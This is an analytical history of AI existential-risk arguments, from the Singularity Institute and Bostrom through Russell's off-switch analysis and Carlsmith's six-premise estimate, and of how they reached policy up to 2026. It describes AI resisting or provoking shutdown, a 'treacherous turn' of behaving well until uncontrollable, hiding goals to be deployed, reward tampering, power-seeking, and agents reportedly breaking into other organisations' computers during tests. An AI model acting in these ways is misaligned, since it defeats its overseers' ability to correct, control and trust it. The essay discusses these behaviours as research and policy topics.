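While critics were writing out the Singularity Institute's argument for themselves, the institute was preparing a version for academics. In January 2011 Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, and Bostrom promised in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011) to set out the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, the evidence for them and the reasons it would matter. Muehlhauser later replaced Bostrom as Salamon's co-author, and in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* he asked LessWrong's readers for comments while the chapter was still under peer review.

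The finished chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), defends three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. These are close to the first three claims made on the blogs, but the third now uses "could", whereas Goertzel had understood the institute to mean "is highly likely to". The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it gives readers less guidance on how worried to be.

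### Critics in the same volume

Eden, Moor and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book in which the chapter appeared, and included short replies to 17 of its 20 chapters. The book's last part is titled "Skepticism".

The philosopher Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which warned builders against choosing the wrong goal and against trusting a system outside the conditions they had tested it in. Allen could not fault this advice, but he compared it to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing newer than 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. He also objected that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how engineers would get there. Allen thought the route mattered because an AI developed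 from self-driving cars might fail differently from one developed from military robots.

In his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson denied that their problem had much to do with AI. He quoted their warning about machines and replaced "machines" with "descendants". He argued that values have always changed between generations and that, as change speeds up, more people will live to see powerful successors whose values they dislike. He called people "value totalitarians" if they would hold back progress until they could control what later minds care about, though he granted that their policy deserved consideration.

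A LessWrong reader answered that earlier generations had disagreed about matters like which god to believe in, and that turning the Earth into a computer would be a much larger break. Another replied that someone could call a nuclear weapon our "child" without owing it a child's freedom. Both replies are fair, but Hanson had also listed what the institute's plan required, and that list has held up well. Transparent AI designs would have to be among the early and efficient ones. Either every team would have to give its AI good values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. Muehlhauser and Salamon had themselves worried about opaque designs with no clear "slot" for a goal, and today's leading systems have such designs.

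Peter Bishop wrote a shorter objection to Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012). He found development probable but wrote "Who knows?" about explosive development. He thought the exercise was useful mainly because it forces people to notice how many assumptions they make.

### Bostrom's book

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed remedies in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2013 MIRI technical report that became a journal article in 2015. Some proposals called for society to regulate research or give up the technology, and others called for engineers to confine an AI from outside or build limits into it. The survey treated Friendly AI as one of several built-in limits. It also considered machines that gain power gradually by taking over more of the economy's work, so it did not depend on a hard takeoff.

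Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected most of what the movement had argued about AI into one book from Oxford University Press. Its preface warns that many of its points are probably wrong. On takeoff, Bostrom offered a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance, which nobody has measured, is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does the work itself, and doubling its intelligence doubles the effort, its intelligence follows the earlier growth equation, with *p* = 1 if recalcitrance stays constant and a higher *p* if it falls.

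The book also named two ways for goals to go wrong. In a "perverse instantiation", the AI achieves the stated goal in a way its builders would hate. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, gives the example of an AI told to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The AI can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so each recount reduces its doubt a little further, and nothing in the goal counts against converting the planet into counting machinery. Bostrom used "treacherous turn" for a danger that a commenter on *Magical Categories* had described in 2008, in which an AI behaves well only until people can no longer control it.

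*Superintelligence* kept the central scenario of the 2000s, in which one system improves very fast, gains a lead that nobody can overcome and remakes the world to suit its goal. Later writers showed that the argument can be made with much weaker assumptions.

### Faults in ordinary machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, uses a cleaning robot as its main example and has very little about superintelligence. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. Its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to work out from occasional feedback which objects are rubbish. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

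Researchers could study all five problems with existing software, without believing in an intelligence explosion. The problems supplied the engineering detail that Allen had found lacking in Yudkowsky's chapter, but not an argument for how accidents would lead to extinction, so someone can take all five seriously and still expect companies to fix them as they fix other faults.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, restored that step to the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He traced the risk to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which becomes more dangerous as machines get better at pursuing it. He wanted machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

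The uncertainty was supposed to solve a problem with off switches. As Burden and colleagues explain, Nate Soares and others had shown in 2015 that simply assigning a value to shutdown fails whatever the value is. If the value is low, the AI resists being switched off, and if it is high, the AI tries to provoke people into switching it off. If the designers make the AI indifferent to shutdown, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

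Russell and his colleagues analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. The robot's options are worth

act at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

switch itself off: 0

let the person decide: 0.9 × 10 = 9

A robot is considering an action that has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, so acting at once is worth 7 on average. If a person with perfect judgement can stop the robot, letting them decide is better, because they will stop it only when the action is bad. But if the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, letting them decide is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, and the robot does better by acting at once. The robot also gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain whether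 the action is good. Russell's method improves on a fixed objective, but it protects least against a machine that knows a great deal and has good reason to distrust human judgement.

It also assumes that designers can decide what a machine is uncertain about, but companies mostly train neural networks instead of specifying their goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued that a network trained this way may learn to exploit people's mistakes if it understands how they evaluate it. They also argued that it may develop goals that carry over to situations its trainers never tested, and seek power as a means to those goals while appearing well behaved.

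Researchers now distinguish outer alignment failures, in which training rewards the wrong thing, from inner alignment failures, in which training rewards the right thing but the network learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. The network in the old tank story resembles an inner alignment failure, since its photographs were labeled correctly but it learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

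The disaster need not involve a single AI or a sudden jump. Burden and colleagues describe a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which organizations hand more and more work to systems whose training rewards fewer *reported* crimes or higher *reported* life satisfaction. The figures keep improving while people lose most of their control over society, too gradually for anyone to identify when it happened.

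### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) came closest to what the critics of 2010 to 2012 had asked for. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, though *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* explains that the views in the report are his own. The report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system does better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what the system could achieve by gaining power over people.

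The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and the probability given to each assumes that the earlier premises are true. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the draft, and one of them, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gave his own probability for each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's product so far | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 55% |
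| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 50% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 40% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
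| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 80% |
| All six | 5.1% | | 3.5% |

The second premise brings back Karnofsky's idea of AI tools. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful, perhaps because collections of specialized programs could do the work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed such a future in 2019. Ngo replied that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. Companies have since been eager to sell AI agents, which suggests that Carlsmith's 80% estimate for the premise was too low.

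Under the third premise, a system can be safe enough without perfect alignment if it would not seek power in the situations it actually meets. Its developers can limit its abilities and surroundings as well as its goals. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance. A system might hide its goals so that it would be deployed, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that people would watch for. His main worry was that developers would misjudge a profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because their competitors were doing so.

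A trillion dollars is about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, so the fourth premise describes harm far short of human extinction. The fifth premise is that the harm would grow much further, and Carlsmith thought people might well stop it before then. Nuclear accidents, for example, led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. But corrections could fail if safer AI costs more or performs worse, since cautious companies would then fall behind. A system could also behave well for years after release because seizing power was not yet worth the risk.

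In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen above 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. Faster progress alone would hardly explain the change, since even if the first two premises were certain, the estimate would be only 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or given some weight to disasters that do not fit the premises, which in 2021 he had thought might add a percentage point or two.

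The total is very sensitive to small changes in the six figures. Cutting each by a quarter would reduce it from 5.1% to about 0.9%. Carlsmith's own optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith therefore met the demand for explicit steps. Readers can change the probability of any step they doubt and see how the total changes, as Kruel had wanted. The deadline also means that many people now alive will find out whether the premises were true. But Carlsmith said his premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. He also deliberately did not ask what would reduce the risk or how such work compares with work on other problems, so his argument omits the early writers' fourth and fifth claims, that AI deserves more effort than any other risk and that work done now can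 help.

### What the reviewers changed

Tarsney's answer was close to Carlsmith's, although he disagreed about five of the six premises. He was more hopeful about avoiding trillion-dollar failures. He also gave the last premise only 80%, because he thought that if AI did take power from people, it might be power that people should already have shared.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but put the probability of catastrophe at about 77%, roughly fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate. He multiplied an 85% chance of APS systems by 2070, a 95% chance that alignment would be hard if they arrived, and a 95% chance of catastrophe given both.

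Soares also objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, which lists what has to go wrong for humanity to lose, when one could equally list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Kruel's calculation then supports the opposite conclusion, since five requirements at 80% each leave humanity only a 33% chance of survival. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review. He argued that avoiding catastrophe up to some date is not enough, and that people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

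Carlsmith knew that adding premises tends to lower the final probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 4.6%. He also reworded it in terms of avoiding disaster and got about 95% for a good outcome. The check is weak because he already knew the answer from the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. Nobody has shown which way of dividing the argument gives better forecasts, so the gap between 3.5% and 77% suggests that spelling out the steps settled little.

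### Twenty years of changes

Burden and colleagues quote an early passage where Yudkowsky describes his "default scenario", in which the first self-improving AI beyond human level "will have, at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power over our world". The nearest counterpart in Carlsmith's report is its fifth premise.

| | Yudkowsky's default scenario | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | The first AI to improve itself beyond human level | Any number of deployed systems, counted together |
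| Takeoff | Power follows from the speed of self-improvement | A fast takeoff makes correction harder, but the argument does not need one |
| Source of the goals | Builders design a Friendly AI | Developers select systems by their behaviour, without directly controlling their goals |
| Confidence | The AI's potential power is "unavoidable" | 40%, if the first four premises are true |

Objections to a hard takeoff would refute the first version of the argument but only lower one or two of the probabilities in the second. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found them rare. Burden and colleagues concluded that this does little to weaken the case for AI risk, because researchers have described plausible disasters that don't involve a jump.

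The change from designed goals to trained ones also undermined the institute's original remedy, because neural networks have no obvious place for developers to write in a Friendly goal. Writers who stated probabilities were not always less confident, and Soares gave a figure of 77%.

### Objections to the newer version

Garfinkel, who later reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasts, became the best-known critic of what he called the classic arguments. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought they had received too little scrutiny, given that they had moved millions of dollars and changed many careers. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still ranked AI safety and governance as high priorities.

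Garfinkel used airplane windows to illustrate the familiar point that engineers do not pick designs at random. Nearly every possible combination of open and closed windows has at least one open, yet planes fly with all of them closed. He also argued that understanding what people want is part of being capable, so developers are unlikely to build a brilliant machine without making any progress on alignment.

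Burden and colleagues replied that developers can correct a bad design only if they notice it, and that an AI's ability to hide its aims might improve suddenly even if its other abilities improved slowly. Another reply was that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are true but incomplete, and that newer arguments supply the missing premises about how people build AI. Garfinkel's example works well against an argument based only on counting goals, but less well against Carlsmith, who gave the corresponding premise a probability of only 40%.

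*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* answered a 158-minute interview with 80 minutes of video. Its author said that a podcast is less suited to close criticism than an article.

Philosophers have since made similar objections in journals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the classic case uses "intelligence" in two senses. An intelligence explosion requires general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at choosing means. If so, the two premises do not together support the conclusion. Carlsmith largely avoids the problem because he defines the systems he considers by the tasks they can do and the plans they can make.

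In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would lean towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no such tendency towards other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the result only weakly supports Bostrom's prediction of disaster.

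In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a June 2026 preprint, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, because an AI that finds some power useful is not necessarily a threat to humanity. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes this strong form. He had already raised five challenges to the mathematical results, including the one by Turner and colleagues, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

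A defender can answer that the fourth premise needs only *some* deployed systems to seek power harmfully, which observation can establish without a theorem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises, called the evidence concerning but inconclusive. It found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. By 2026, AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers while trying to do well on tests. These cases make the fourth premise more believable, but they fall far short of establishing the fifth, where Thorstad's objection is strongest.

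### Who gets the credit

Burden and colleagues treat almost everything before 2000 as speculation. They present Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two main figures of the next period, and say they used decision theory to reason about AI and helped standardize the field's vocabulary. This is generous to Yudkowsky, whose *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contained no formulas for its main ideas. Burden and colleagues say that *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning together attracted researchers and money, and that deep learning made the later experiments possible. They also welcome criticism of the early assumptions as progress.

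Carlsmith's list of people who had raised the concern begins with Yudkowsky, citing his 2008 chapter. Carlsmith thinks the basic argument has not changed since then, though some writers think it has drifted. The argument is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower people.

Academics had also worried about wrong objectives before the rationalists did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people should be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, and Russell drew on him. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. Researchers in machine ethics were meanwhile studying how to make automated decisions moral, mostly without discussing superintelligence. The early rationalists therefore deserve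 less credit for noticing that objectives can go wrong than for insisting, when few academics would, that the problem could be fatal and that people should work on it in advance.

After about 2010, it is hard to tell which academic work was independent of the rationalist writing. Russell and Norvig's third edition discussed Friendly AI. Christiano, one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, had worked on a logic paper with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013, and Amodei had commented on Karnofsky's review of the institute in 2012.

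## What reached policy and what did not

In early 2015 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and few politicians had reason to know of them. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed a warning that people might lose control of AI systems. Much of what happened between those dates began with the Puerto Rico conference that had so impressed Karnofsky.

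### The open letter and the money

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, organized the conference. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, had earlier matched donations to the Singularity Institute. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. They could sign without accepting anything in Bostrom's book. The letter gives no date for advanced AI and does not mention an intelligence explosion or extinction. Loss of control appears only in an attached list of research topics, among many others. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, as much as MIRI and the Oxford institute together spent in five years.

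That August, Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy published a first overview of the subject, which they labelled "shallow". They did not know when human-level AI would come, whether it would act as an agent, or whether narrower programs would change the world first. They were also unsure how fast it would improve, since chess programs had taken decades to go from matching strong players to beating everyone. They still decided that a plausible danger with enormous stakes was worth preparing for. This reasoning is close to the Singularity Institute's cautious argument of 2010 and far from Yudkowsky's forecasts.

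Early rationalist writers interpreted the open letter in an odd way. If the signers meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, that was also a reason to prepare, because the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. Neglect does make a grant more useful, though it doesn't make the danger more likely, so this reasoning is less circular than it looks. But it left almost no way for the letter to count against putting AI risk first.

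The overview also gave weight to dangers that MIRI had mostly not addressed, such as surveillance and AI weapons. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks might be a country using AI to run its military strategy, which could upset nuclear deterrence.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some of its grants were:

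| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | Research grants after the conference |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million | General support |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | Stuart Russell's new research centre |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support over three years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million | Policy research in Washington over five years |
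| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million | General support over two years |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | General support |

MIRI's largest grant was about a seventh of what the Georgetown centre received. The OpenAI grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. People who fear AI can complain that this money helped a company that later sped up the AI race, and people who don't can point out how few people were involved.

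Jason Matheny, who Muehlhauser had said came to the subject through *Astronomical Waste*, founded the Georgetown centre after running the research agency of the American intelligence services. He later worked in Joe Biden's White House, and in 2022 he became head of RAND, which carried out Congress's assessment of catastrophic risks. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Matheny's career can't prove that *Astronomical Waste* led to the reporting rule, but it shows how someone could carry an idea from the paper into federal policy.

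### The statement, Bletchley and the safety report

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little, and in Time magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. People in the room laughed when a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die.

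Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how or when AI might kill everyone, so people who disagreed about both could sign. "Alongside" is also much weaker than the early writers' claim that AI deserves more effort than any other risk. Ord's figures and those of the forecasting tournament's experts would have supported a stronger word, at least for extinction.

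Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the sentence in a speech that October. He said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of a "super intelligence", but added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked with Turing during the war. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among their concerns, but did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

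Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test AI models. Christiano, who had written a logic paper with Yudkowsky, became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. The British institute later tested GPT-6 Astra.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help write. The latest edition, from February 2026, describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Its contributors judged that existing systems could not yet cause this, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. They also considered several paths for AI up to 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration if AI speeds up AI research. The report comes closer than any other government-backed text to engaging with the intelligence explosion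 as a real question. It appeared five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its judgement about existing systems may already need revising.

By February 2025, political interest in AI risk had weakened. At the Paris AI summit that month, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### Laws with penalties

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

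Legislators copied word for word the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control into the act's preamble. They also listed the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, the closest any major AI law comes to addressing recursive self-improvement. A preamble guides courts but creates no duties of its own. However, most large developers have signed the code of practice, which commits them to assess four specified risks, including loss of control.

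In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill, co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's political arm, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One of the causes they listed is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

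California's damage threshold is a thousandth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so a legislator who finds the idea of human extinction absurd can still vote for the law.

### "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same meaning in American law as the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, would seem to meet this definition because it recommends routes.

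The early writers used the word "superintelligence" mainly as a warning. Trump's order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, praises the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The newspaper described the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Trump's science adviser has until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. If that definition matched the early writers' own, existing AI would probably not qualify.

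The same day, Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed a White House accord on AI. They promised four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to monitor those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the companies' commitments to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". So a president has signed a text about alignment, a word few people outside AI research had heard in this sense a decade earlier. The accord is voluntary, although Arnold & Porter point out that a company that breaks a public promise may face a lawsuit for deceptive practices. The signatories also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

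The agreement with China is vaguer. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on "risks and benefits". It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

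Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent reported one specific result, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the more general Chinese account, Xi urged that AI remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that to other major military action. His version addresses the danger Amodei had raised in 2015 more directly than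 it addresses anything in Yudkowsky's early essays.

The only prominent recent text to use "superintelligence" in its original sense came from outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public clearly supports it. Five Nobel laureates signed the call. Neither the accord nor the dialogue includes anything close to such a ban.

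### The texts against the original claims

| Text | Near arrival | Rapid self-improvement | Dangerous goals | Priority over other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | No date | Absent | Mild: AI must do what people want | No |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No date | Absent | Extinction possible, cause left open | No, "alongside" others |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Rapid, uncertain change | Absent | Possible "issues of control" | No |
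| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Uncertain, with scenarios to 2030 | One possibility | Possible, experts disagree | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Absent | Models that train other models, in the preamble | A risk to assess | No |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Absent | Absent | One cause of catastrophe among several | No |
| Call for a ban, 2025 | Companies' stated aim within a decade | Absent | Yes, up to extinction | No ranking |
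| White House accord, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Mild: unintended hacking | No |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Human control as an aim | No |

The claim about dangerous goals spread furthest, usually in wording that would also cover an ordinary software fault. None of the policy texts ranks AI above every other risk or mentions Friendly AI, the institute's original remedy. Governments most readily accepted the claim that work done in advance can change the outcome, which the early writers had hardly defended. Testing institutes, safety plans and incident reports make sense only if somebody can use them to prevent harm.

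### Why governments listened

The quality of the arguments is unlikely to fully explain their success, although supporters naturally credit it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published most of the case by 2008, and no government held a summit about it. Fifteen years later, when AI had changed much more than the arguments had, 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit within a year of ChatGPT's release.

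Impressive AI systems explain when people became alarmed, but not why some of them feared extinction. Many people alarmed by ChatGPT in 2023 worried about exam cheating, propaganda or jobs. The argument linking AI to extinction was already available because a few people had spent two decades making it.

The scientists' authority mattered too, since Sunak could quote Hinton and Bengio to an audience that would have ignored a blogger. But Hinton said in 2023 that until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it was 20 years or less. New systems had persuaded him, and he then helped persuade politicians, so the effect of the systems is hard to separate from the effect of the scientists' authority.

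Critics focus on funding. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a smaller organization, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. By Stephen McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $300 million on AI safety by then. Such funding determines who is available when a minister wants advice. But it had led to little legislation before ChatGPT, and opponents of regulation have money as well. In 2025 technology investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws. Its backers included Greg Brockman, who had signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

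The most plausible account combines these explanations. New systems made politicians want advice, and donors had already funded people who could give it. This doesn't show whether the advice was right.

Sociologists and other researchers have studied those people as a community. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral conviction with claims to knowledge. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from an effective altruist charity, win a prize judged by people from the same forum, and then take a job that the same donor pays for. These ties are a reason to count agreement inside the community as fewer independent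 opinions than the number of people who agree. Many young fields have similar ties, which are not evidence that their conclusions are false.

Most outside experts have not weighed the arguments either. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which means few of them could have accepted or rejected Omohundro's argument by name. The least worried were also the least familiar with safety concepts. The survey can't show whether they were less worried because they hadn't done the reading, as defenders can argue, or had read less because they were less worried.

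### The dispute over present harms

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered that the harms of AI, such as exploited workers, biased decisions and synthetic propaganda, "are real and present" and come from companies' choices. A Nature editorial that June asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. More than 100 civil society groups and experts called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity because it gave too little room to workers and communities that AI already affects. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made the same point in London on the summit's first day when she asked whether it is not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

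One of the critics' two charges is about where the ideas came from. Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that transhumanism, rationalism, longtermism and related movements share roots in eugenics, and that the race to build AGI comes from the same ideals. Some of this history is real, as the extropian mailing list shows. It may help explain why the early writers cared so much about distant galaxies, but it can't settle whether an AI would resist being switched off.

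Researchers can test the other charge, that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about the public, but weaker evidence about officials and donors, who have to choose between priorities on fixed budgets.

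The critics can find less support in the laws than in the summits. Most of the EU's AI Act concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and only a small part covers general-purpose models. The same autumn California passed SB 53, it also passed a law on companion chatbots, partly to protect children from encouragement to harm themselves. Some remedies serve both camps, since an auditor who can inspect a model for dangerous abilities can usually inspect it for bias too.

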